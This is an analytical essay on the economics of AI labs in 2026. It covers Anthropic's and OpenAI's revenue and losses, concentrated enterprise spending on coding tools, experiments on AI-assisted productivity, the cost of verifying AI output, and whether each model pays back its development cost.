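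Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so in 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to users of its free and cheapest plans. CNBC reported in March that the test had reached $100 million in annualized revenue within two months. That is 0.25% of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue, although advertising sales may have grown a lot since March. Anthropic has promised to keep advertisements out of Claude.

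The two companies' totals are not directly comparable. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, when a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost, while OpenAI counts only its own cut of about 20 cents as revenue. Accounting rules allow both methods.

Anthropic estimated that people and companies who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

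### How much of it is coding

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture-capital firm's annual report on what companies spend on AI, breaks that spending down by use. Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic, so it has an interest in finding a large market. It surveyed nearly 400 American executives who oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending, and combined their answers with its own analysis of suppliers (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) describes the results as annual rates as of September, so they resemble run rates more than a year's sales.

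| Business spending on AI applications | 2025 | September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $4.4 billion | $34.0 billion | 7.7 times |
| Chatbots and general assistants | $8.3 billion | $25.0 billion | 3.0 times |
| Everything else | $6.3 billion | $18.3 billion | 2.9 times |
| Total | $19.0 billion | $77.3 billion | 4.1 times |

The 2025 figures for coding and chatbots are calculated from Menlo's growth rates, and subtracting them from the 2025 total gives the rest. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together account for $24 billion of the coding total, up from about $1 billion a year earlier.

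Companies spend about 140 times as much on AI for coding as all research mathematicians would if each bought a top individual plan. Coding, like mathematics, has checkable answers, so these clearly do not keep a market small and may even help sales. Menlo attributes the lead of coding and chatbots to settings where agents can act, learn the routine and verify the results. Newport gives a similar explanation for why coding tools took off.

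Spending on applications other than coding tripled in a year to $43 billion, so Menlo's figures only partly support the claim that coding is the exception. But more than half of that money went to general chatbots and assistants, which employees can use for anything, including programming. Buying an assistant for each employee also doesn't show that anybody does useful work with it. The remaining $18 billion covers every specialized use, from health care to personnel management.

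Menlo's totals may also be too high. It estimates that businesses spend $122.7 billion a year on AI from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion for Anthropic and about $20 billion for the business half of OpenAI. The other $35 billion would have to come from Google, growth during the quarter and sales through Microsoft that OpenAI does not book in full, which is possible but seems like a lot.

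Actual payments suggest a heavier dependence on programmers. Ramp, which handles cards and bills for American businesses, can see what its customers pay to AI companies and, since November, which department is paying. Its economist Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could classify. The labs' own coding products make up only about 20 percent of the $122.7 billion in Menlo's estimate, but that share leaves out the tokens that other coding companies, such as Cursor, buy from the labs and those that engineering teams buy directly. Ramp's figure may overstate coding's share, because its customers include many start-ups and an engineering team may use tokens to run a customer-service chatbot. The true share for coding is probably between the two, and higher for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

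This income is less secure if customers can easily switch providers. Rojas argues that they rarely switch, because a team builds its tests and review process around one assistant. In *Anthropic* (2026), PitchBook also expects switching costs to outlast any lead on benchmarks, but it calls Anthropic's dependence on coding a concentration risk, because revenue could shrink before the company has diversified. Sacra describes customers who use both leading labs and move work between them with each new release. One such customer, the legal software company Spellbook, reportedly moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product for lawyers.

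### A few customers buy most of it

More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 30. Together they spent $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers spent an average of roughly $230 each. Of the larger customers, more than 1,900 spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

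Anthropic's five largest customers contributed about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months, an average of some $1.7 billion each, and none accounted for more than 10 percent. Their combined share was 21 percent in the third quarter, and if the top five were the same companies throughout, it must have been about 29 percent in the first half. So Anthropic is becoming less dependent on them, though losing even one would hurt its revenue.

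Much of the growth comes from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers who together spent $1 million a year ago now spend about $9 million, after accounting for those who left. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) describes a related shift in Menlo's data, from buying access for employees to paying for work that agents do. An employee needs only one subscription, but agents working on that employee's behalf can use tokens with no obvious limit.

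Spending is also very uneven. Among Ramp's customers, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The median firm in that top 1 percent spends $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. That is about $122,000 a year, slightly more than the median pay of an American mathematician, compared with $196. Kharazian describes the heaviest spenders as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Many such companies depend on investors' money, so a fall in enthusiasm for AI could reduce the labs' sales while also making it harder for the labs to raise money.

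### Why a capable model can save its buyer little

Suppose a worker would charge w to do a task. A model can attempt it at a cost of a, somebody must spend c to check the result, and the model succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the worker does the task by hand. Without AI the task costs w. With AI it costs a + c every time, plus w whenever the model fails, for an average of a + c + (1 − p)w. The difference between the two is

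saving = pw − c − a.

Take a task that costs $100 by hand and $5 to run on a model.

| Success rate | Cost of checking | Saving per task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 | $25 |
| 50% | $60 | −$15 |
| 90% | $20 | $65 |
| 90% | $60 | $25 |

A model that fails half the time can be worth buying if its mistakes are easy to spot, and it can save as much as a model that succeeds nine times in ten but makes mistakes that are hard to spot. The buyer breaks even when the success rate equals (c + a)/w, where c is the cost of checking the output, a is the cost of running the model, and w is the cost of doing the work without it. The break-even rate is 25 percent when checking is cheap and 65 percent when it is expensive. Skills transferred from mathematics would raise the success rate, but they would not necessarily reduce the cost of checking.

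Price matters much less in this example. If the model were free, the buyer would save only another $5 per task. With a 90 percent success rate and $20 of checking, the buyer would gain at any price below $70. How much of that $70 the lab can charge depends on what a competing lab would accept for the same work.

The formula assumes that checking catches every mistake. If checking misses one failure in five, a model with a 90 percent success rate leaves an undetected error in 2 percent of tasks. If each of these errors costs the buyer $5,000, as an error in a contract might, that is $4,900 more than redoing the task would have cost. The average saving then falls by $98 per task, which turns a saving of $65 into a loss of $33.

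When little is at stake, the buyer may do better not to check the work. If a mistake costs only $50, skipping the check saves $100 − $5 − (10% × $50), or $90 per task. This may partly explain why chatbots sell well for first drafts and internal notes.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) sets out a theory of the whole economy built around this problem. In this theory, the cost of automating a task falls rapidly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. Catalini, Hui and Wu call the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap", and expect it to widen. Extra AI output then adds value only as far as people can verify it. They argue that this is why the first popular products were chat, images and short pieces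 of code, which a person can check in seconds.

They also predict that many companies will use unverified work anyway, because someone else bears the harm. In the example above, suppose a mistake does $5,000 of damage but the company that made it pays only $200. Without checking, the company saves $100 − $5 − (10% × $200), or $75 per task, compared with $65 with a perfect check. Everyone else loses an average of $480 per task. On this account, the labs could sell a lot of AI to customers who gain more from it than society does.

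Catalini and colleagues think that using one model to check another creates false confidence, because the two models share blind spots. A finding from the Center for AI Safety supports this view. Its automatic judge passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human judges did. Ordinary software tests run the program, so they do not depend on a model's opinion.

This is a theory, and Catalini and colleagues do not measure what checking costs in actual companies. Spending on AI coding has grown nearly eightfold since 2025, although agents now write long programs that nobody could check in seconds. Either tests do most of the checking or companies are accepting code that nobody has examined closely, and we cannot tell which from sales figures. The labs have a further problem if Catalini and colleagues are right to expect that the price of measurable work will fall toward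 the cost of the computing, while the profit goes to whoever can vouch for the result and pay if it is wrong.

### Experiments with programmers

Buyers' estimates of what AI saves them can be badly wrong. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) followed 16 experienced programmers through 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

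The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent longer, but even the low end is far from the saving they believed they had made.

The formula helps explain the result. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, so p was low, and they spent time reading and repairing the rest. They also knew their projects well enough to do the work quickly by hand, so w was small compared with the time needed to check the AI's work. A newcomer to the code might have saved time with the same tool.

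In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, covering 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, February 2026). The ten programmers who had taken part in the first study now finished about 18 percent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The new recruits were an estimated 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower, so both results are consistent with no effect.

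These estimates are probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some declined to join the study. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, so the tasks on which AI helps most were likely missing. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were too unreliable to show by how much.

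*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found gains in a bigger experiment, even with older tools. It combined three trials covering 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. Each trial gave a randomly chosen group an assistant that suggests code. Those with the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, though this estimate is also imprecise, and less experienced programmers gained more. METR measured time, but this study counted completed tasks, which can overstate the benefit if people split their work into smaller pieces.

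METR's second trial allowed coding agents such as Claude Code, the kind of product that brought in most of the coding revenue in 2026. But METR had trouble measuring the time of programmers who ran several agents at once, so the trial is a poor guide to how much time agents save. Customers' spending is growing rapidly, which is some evidence that the newer tools help more. But the programmers in METR's first study would gladly have kept paying for a tool that slowed them down, which is a reason to be cautious about that evidence.

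### Experiments in other office work

The largest number of reported gains comes from short tasks that researchers set and graded. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave 127 law students six legal assignments. For each assignment, they randomly chose whether a student worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up real sources. Where the gains were statistically significant, o1-preview raised productivity by 34 to 140 percent and Vincent by about 38 to 115 percent. But o1-preview also led to more invented material, while students using Vincent invented no more than those working without AI. A tool that cites its sources makes checking cheaper, and going by the formula, that could matter as much to a law firm as a more capable model.

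In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested 758 management consultants. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access to it finished 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster, and graders rated their work much higher. The researchers also chose one business problem on which the model tended to give a plausible wrong answer. Consultants without AI were right 84 percent of the time, compared with only 60 to 70 percent for those with it. The main problem was missed mistakes, because skilled consultants who could have checked the model's answer did not check it well enough.

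Customer support is now the fastest-growing use in Ramp's data. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an assistant, which suggested replies that agents could choose whether to send. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, with gains of about 30 percent for the least experienced and little for the best. The company did not randomize which agents got the assistant first, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it comes from many months of real work.

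The effects look smaller when researchers study people doing their normal jobs. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues studied 7,137 employees at 66 large companies for six months after each company gave a random selection of them Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the second half of the trial, the 80 percent of selected employees who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers found no change in the amount or kind of work people did. Two hours is about 5 percent of a working week, and the employer gains only if the employee uses that time for something valuable.

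These experiments contradict the idea that AI is useful only for coding and mathematics. They also show how a large gain on a task can become a small one for a company. If a model doubles the speed of a task that takes 10 percent of someone's week, it frees 5 percent of the week but doesn't reduce the time spent in meetings, waiting for colleagues or deciding what to do. As with coding, most of the models tested are at least two years old, so current ones are likely to produce larger gains.

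### Company surveys and national statistics

Surveys of whole companies show little effect. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. Even a tiny effect counts towards that share, and the answers are executives' impressions. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their companies used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

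Estimates of AI use depend on what counts as use. Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. Ramp's data give a higher figure, with 56.8 percent of businesses paying for AI in October, because Ramp's customers are more technical than the average business. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup reported that 53 percent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily.

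Official productivity figures show no obvious surge. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Many things besides AI affect this rate, so it cannot show how much AI contributed.

### Why sales can soar while the gains stay faint

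The simplest explanation for AI's small effect on national statistics is that spending on it is still small relative to the economy. Menlo estimates that businesses spend $177 billion a year on using AI, including applications and direct purchases of tokens. Even if all of that spending were American, it would be about half a percent of US output of roughly $32 trillion. If every dollar produced two dollars of benefit, the net gain would also be about half a percent of output. The labs can therefore grow extremely fast with hardly any effect on national statistics.

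The Gallup figures lead to a similar conclusion. If the 16 percent of employees who use AI daily got 10 percent more done and nobody else gained anything, national output per hour would be 1.6 percent higher. Spread over three years, that gain would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, well within its normal variation.

Small shares also explain much of the result for individual companies. At the median in Ramp's data, a company with 1,000 employees spends $196,000 a year on AI. If it gets back three times as much, its profit rises by $392,000. An executive at a company that earns $20 million could easily miss that increase of about 2 percent. Companies that spend thousands of dollars per employee should see a clear effect, good or bad, but there are too few of them to noticeably change an average.

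Delay probably also helps explain why the gains so far are small. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. Productivity jumped in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first central power stations, once companies had redesigned factories around many small motors. A company that gives its lawyers a chatbot may likewise gain little until it changes how it drafts and approves contracts. But gains would be small today whether larger ones were delayed or never coming, so small gains alone are not evidence that large ones will follow.

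Some customers may be experimenting. Menlo found that 55 percent of the increase in AI spending came from new budgets, with the rest from existing software and labor budgets. Spending from new budgets adds to a company's costs immediately, whatever it brings in later. *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software*, in The Information, reports a shift from traditional software, with AI suppliers receiving 8 percent of spending in data from the purchasing-software company Zip. Anthropic's retention figure is hard to explain by experiments alone, since customers do not usually increase their spending ninefold after a failed trial. However, the figure is an average weighted toward the biggest spenders, so many smaller customers may still be experimenting.

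Competition can also pass the gains on to customers. If every software company writes code at half the cost, each may have to lower its prices until profits return to where they started. This would explain McKinsey's result but not the official productivity figures, because lower prices for the same products should show up as higher real output. The labs' own customers have already benefited in this way. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

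Part of the gain may be missing from official figures because so much of the spending goes to programming. Companies write a lot of software for their own use. This software has no market price, so statisticians value it mainly by what it cost to write. If a team writes twice as much software for the same pay, measured output barely changes until the software improves something that the company sells.

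Concentrated spending and small shares are enough to explain most of why sales are growing fast without a visible effect on the wider economy. They imply that the labs' sales so far depend on a few thousand heavy users. The lack of a wider effect is therefore weak evidence that those customers are wasting their money, and sales growth is also weak evidence that the typical company benefits.

Growth now depends on whether other companies and departments start to spend on AI as engineering teams have. In Ramp's October data, total AI spending rose only 1.65 percent in a month, and engineering spending was below its summer peak. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate grew faster, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, or about 7 percent a month, so Ramp's customers are not typical of Anthropic's. The best sign of wider demand is customer support, whose share of classified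 spending on Ramp rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. But Kharazian expects support teams to choose cheap, fast models over the labs' most profitable ones.

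## What it costs to serve customers and to keep improving the models

Anthropic's $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 left a surplus of $7.1 billion or a loss of $23.3 billion, depending on which costs one subtracts. Much of the disagreement over whether AI is profitable comes from people subtracting different costs or looking at different labs.

### Three layers of cost

Inference is the cost most closely tied to sales. Gross profit is revenue minus inference and smaller direct costs, such as customer support. If gross profit is negative, every new customer adds to the lab's losses. Labs also spend money on training and research, including researchers' pay and the failed experiments behind each finished model. A lab could stop this spending and still have a model to sell, at least for a while. The remaining costs include sales staff, advertising and lawyers. Operating profit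 is revenue minus all of these costs.

Labs also publish an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out employees' pay in shares and some other costs that use no cash. Net profit includes items from outside the daily business, such as interest, taxes and changes in the value of the company's debts. Anthropic's third quarter looks like this in the figures that Sacra took from the company's prospectus:

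| Measure | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | 100% |
| Revenue minus all computing | $7.1 billion | 42% |
| Adjusted operating profit | $2.5 billion | 15% |
| Operating profit | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| Net profit | −$23.3 billion | −137% |

These measures explain why two accounts published within a week of each other disagreed about whether Anthropic was profitable. On October 28, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company is profitable and pointed to its positive cash flow. On November 2, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), called profit "still elusive" and cited a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year.

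Revaluations of convertible notes and similar instruments account for $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104.0 billion net loss. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into $1 billion of shares, and the share price then triples. The note is now worth $3 billion, so the company records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no money. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because they will own a smaller part of the company once the note converts. Anthropic's revaluations are large because investors came to value the company much more highly, so they are poor evidence that it sells AI at a loss.

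The adjusted figure also leaves out pay in shares, which is a more serious omission because a lab that stopped granting shares would probably have to pay higher salaries. Anthropic's adjusted and ordinary operating profit differed by $3.1 billion in its third quarter. About $2 billion of that went to matching employees' donations to charity, and most of the rest was pay in shares.

Even the gross margin depends on how one counts the cost of serving free users. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) cite reports that OpenAI had a gross margin of 33 percent in 2025 and spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users. Subtracting only that $4.5 billion from revenue of $13.1 billion would give a margin of 66 percent. A defender can argue that free use is advertising, and Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI counted the computing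 for free users as a marketing cost in the first half of 2025, but OpenAI still has to pay for it.

Estimates for Anthropic also differ widely. Before the company published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) put its gross margin in the second quarter at about 44 percent. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, uses a figure nearly twice as high. Anthropic spent 48 percent of its second-quarter revenue on computing in total, including training, so PitchBook's estimate was probably too low. If the 85 percent is a gross margin for the same period, at most about a third of that spending went to serving customers.

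### A profit on every model and a loss every year

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 interview that a lab can report yearly losses even if its models are profitable. In his example, a model that cost $100 million to develop earns $200 million the following year, so it makes a profit of $100 million over its life. But in that second year the company also spends $1 billion on the next model, so it reports a loss of $800 million. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the same argument to Sam Altman, OpenAI's head.

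If each model keeps earning twice what it cost, the losses continue to grow until spending slows down.

| Year | Earned by the current model | Spent on the next one | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4, with slower growth in spending | $20 billion | $15 billion | +$5 billion |

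The general rule is simple. Suppose a lab is selling a model that cost C to develop. The model earns r times its own cost, and the next one costs g times as much. The result for the year is then

(r − g) × C.

With r = 2 and g = 10, the lab loses eight times the cost of its current model. It makes a profit in any year when the next model costs less than twice as much as the current one (g < 2).

This argument assumes that each model pays back its cost, so the $200 million has to be what remains after inference. If it is revenue and inference takes half of it, the model only breaks even. With a gross margin of 30 percent, only $60 million remains after inference and the model loses $40 million, and spending less on later models would not change that.

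Fast growth also makes the newest model by far the largest investment. The first two models in the example make a combined profit of $1.1 billion. If the third costs $10 billion and earns only $5 billion, its $5 billion loss is more than four times that profit. Past successes are therefore less reassuring when each model costs ten times as much as the last.

Critics mostly attack the assumption that spending can slow down. They argue that a lab that stops training will soon lose many of its customers to rivals with better models. They therefore see research as a cost of staying in business, and think it makes little sense to call a lab profitable without counting that cost. Anthropic's own prospectus gives them some support. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research.

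The objection is strongest when one lab slows down alone. If investors became unwilling to fund tenfold increases for any lab, all the labs would have to slow down at about the same time. Each model would then earn more because it would take longer for a better one to replace it. But competing labs have no easy way to coordinate a slowdown, and each would gain by being the last to slow down.

### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

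Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. Because financial figures exist only for the company as a whole, they counted everything OpenAI sold during those four months. They published their estimates in January 2026, then in March raised the estimate for inference costs and lowered the one for marketing costs.

OpenAI had revenue of about $6 billion in the period. Inference for paying and free users cost $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion and a gross margin of around 30 percent. Staff outside research cost another $1 billion, sales and marketing $0.5 billion, and offices, lawyers and administration $0.2 billion. On the unrounded figures, OpenAI's margin after these costs but before research spending was about −5 percent, with a 90 percent interval from −30 to +10 percent. This margin excludes the roughly 20 percent of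 revenue, or about $1.2 billion, that OpenAI owed Microsoft under a long-standing agreement.

Sevilla and colleagues then compared the gross profit with the cost of research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5 came out, two and a half times the gross profit it made in the four months after. At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to pay for that research, but they say Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within about three months.

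Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that counting four months of research is somewhat arbitrary. It leaves out earlier work that GPT-5 built on but includes research that will help later models. They estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, and later figures put the total at about $19 billion. If the four months before GPT-5 cost proportionally more, the model would have needed about 13 months.

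So Amodei's first assumption was probably false for OpenAI in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues still think labs may well become profitable, because revenue was tripling every year and business customers were becoming less likely to leave. They compare the labs with Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. Epoch AI has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, but says neither company reviewed the analysis.

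### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's financial results for 2026 are much better than these 2025 figures for OpenAI. The 2026 figures in its amended prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), are unaudited, as Rijo notes.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
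| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

The first-quarter computing and operating figures come from subtracting later quarters from the totals. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). That figure tripled in half a year because revenue rose more than fivefold while the cost of computing less than doubled.

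In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, which came entirely from the first quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that the second quarter's profit of $974 million was the company's first operating profit. That quarter is better evidence of profitability than any estimate of one model's lifetime profit. Revenue covered inference, the training of the next models, research and all other costs, so the result doesn't depend on how research costs are divided among models.

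A growing lab can temporarily show a profit because it cannot find enough computing to buy. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter, while its computing costs grew by about 64 percent. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 47 percent and computing costs by 78 percent as the company rented extra machines at short notice. Some of the second quarter's profit may therefore have come from delayed spending on computing.

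In May, Marcus had doubted that Anthropic's first projected profit would last. The forecast was $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion. According to Futurum Group, Anthropic itself warned that spending on data centers could push later quarters back into loss. The actual profit was much higher than the forecast, but Marcus was right on the official measure, because Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million one quarter later.

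His reason was that one-off items can make a single quarter look better, but the largest unusual item in the third quarter reduced profit. Anthropic recorded about $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without them, it would have had an operating profit of $1.4 billion. In July, SemiAnalysis's *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a profit of more than $1 billion. That forecast was wrong if it meant ordinary operating profit, but it would have been right without the donation charges.

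The other cause of the loss is more worrying for the business. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing bill, under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts. If the short-term machines cost 50 percent more, this premium would explain the whole fall in revenue per dollar of computing from $2.08 to $1.72, provided that Anthropic rented few such machines in the second quarter. If the premium was smaller, lower prices or heavier spending on research must also have contributed. Nolan reports that adjusted operating profit still rose slightly in dollars but fell from 19 to 15 percent of revenue.

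Anthropic hopes to replace the short-term machines with cheaper long-term capacity. Short-term rentals are expensive partly because the customer can stop renting at short notice. Long-term capacity would improve Anthropic's margin if demand keeps growing, but the company would still have to pay for it if demand falls.

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year, despite an operating loss of $1.3 billion. Pay in shares and the matched donations reduce profit without using cash. The company spent only $482 million on buildings, chips and other equipment in the first half, compared with about $8.9 billion on computing, because it rented nearly all of its machines. A company records rent as an expense while it uses the machines, but when it buys a chip, it pays at once and spreads the expense over several years. Tully reports that Anthropic is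 starting to buy some of its own chips, so it could spend far more cash than its profit figures suggest.

### OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI is losing much more. In 2025 it had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times. About $19 billion of the costs went to research and development and nearly $6 billion to sales and marketing. Even without research and development, its costs would have been about $15 billion, $2 billion more than its revenue, so its losses did not come only from investing in the next model.

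*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts the operating loss at $20.9 billion and the net loss at $60.4 billion. As with Anthropic, the net loss is a poor guide to the business. Sevilla and colleagues note that a similar revaluation reportedly made up half of OpenAI's net loss in the first half of 2025.

Cape Fear Advisors also report that OpenAI paid Microsoft about 81 percent of its cost of revenue (the direct cost of delivering its products) and nearly half of its $34 billion in total costs. Part of OpenAI's loss is therefore income for Microsoft, which also owns a share of OpenAI. The AI industry as a whole could be profitable even while OpenAI loses money, because cloud companies and chip makers charge a markup on every machine OpenAI uses.

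OpenAI's revenue rose to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal and reported by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The loss for each dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 because costs grew by a smaller percentage than revenue. In dollars, costs still grew more, rising by about $4.1 billion between the two quarters while revenue rose by about $3.3 billion.

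The $10.9 billion loss excludes share-based pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for each dollar of revenue. The article also warns that an operating loss can differ considerably from the cash spent.

Different accounting for cloud sales does not explain why Anthropic's adjusted margin was +15 percent and OpenAI's −109 percent. If the cloud companies' fees, which Anthropic counts as a cost, were about 7.5 percent of revenue, as in Peterson's figures for 2025, they came to about $1.3 billion in the third quarter. Subtracting them from both revenue and costs would raise Anthropic's adjusted margin from 15 to about 16 percent. If OpenAI counted its partners' sales in full, it would report more revenue but would still have lost $10.9 billion.

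The difference in customers is a more likely explanation. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and serving the many who pay nothing adds to inference costs but brings in little advertising income. OpenAI may also spend more on research relative to its sales, as it did in 2025, when research alone cost almost one and a half times its revenue.

### Who benefits when AI gets cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (September 2026) estimated that the inference cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

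Cheaper inference can help a lab a lot or hardly at all, depending on its competitors. Suppose a lab sells a task for $1.00 and spends 40 cents on inference, a gross margin of 60 percent. A year later, inference for the same task costs about 3 cents.

| | Price | Inference | Gross margin | Gross profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1.00 | $0.40 | 60% | $0.60 |
| A year later, same price | $1.00 | $0.03 | 97% | $0.97 |
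| A year later, price also falls 13-fold | $0.077 | $0.031 | 60% | $0.046 |

In the last row, the gross margin is as high as before, but the lab has to sell 13 times as many tasks to earn the same gross profit. Research does not become 13 times cheaper. A steady gross margin therefore does little to help a lab cover large research costs unless the number of tasks grows at least as fast as the price falls.

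Comparisons like Epoch AI's usually rely on the prices that users pay. If this one does too, customers have already received most of the benefit of cheaper inference. But few of the labs' customers still buy the level of ability available in January 2025. Most move to newer models, which cost much more than that older level does today. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by only about 3 percent, far less than a 13-fold fall. Customers pay the labs' highest prices for work that cheaper models cannot do well enough. Anthropic charges $10 for a million tokens of output from Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1, according to Sacra. Willison used the same $50 price for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

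This suggests that the labs can charge a lot while their models are ahead, but that this advantage disappears quickly. If the price of a fixed level of ability falls 13-fold in a year, what Fable 5.1 does for $50 should cost about $4 a year from now, whether Anthropic or somebody else sells it. A model would therefore need to be extremely profitable in its first year. The critics' objection to Amodei's argument is strongest here, because the falling price of old models forces a lab to keep paying for new ones.

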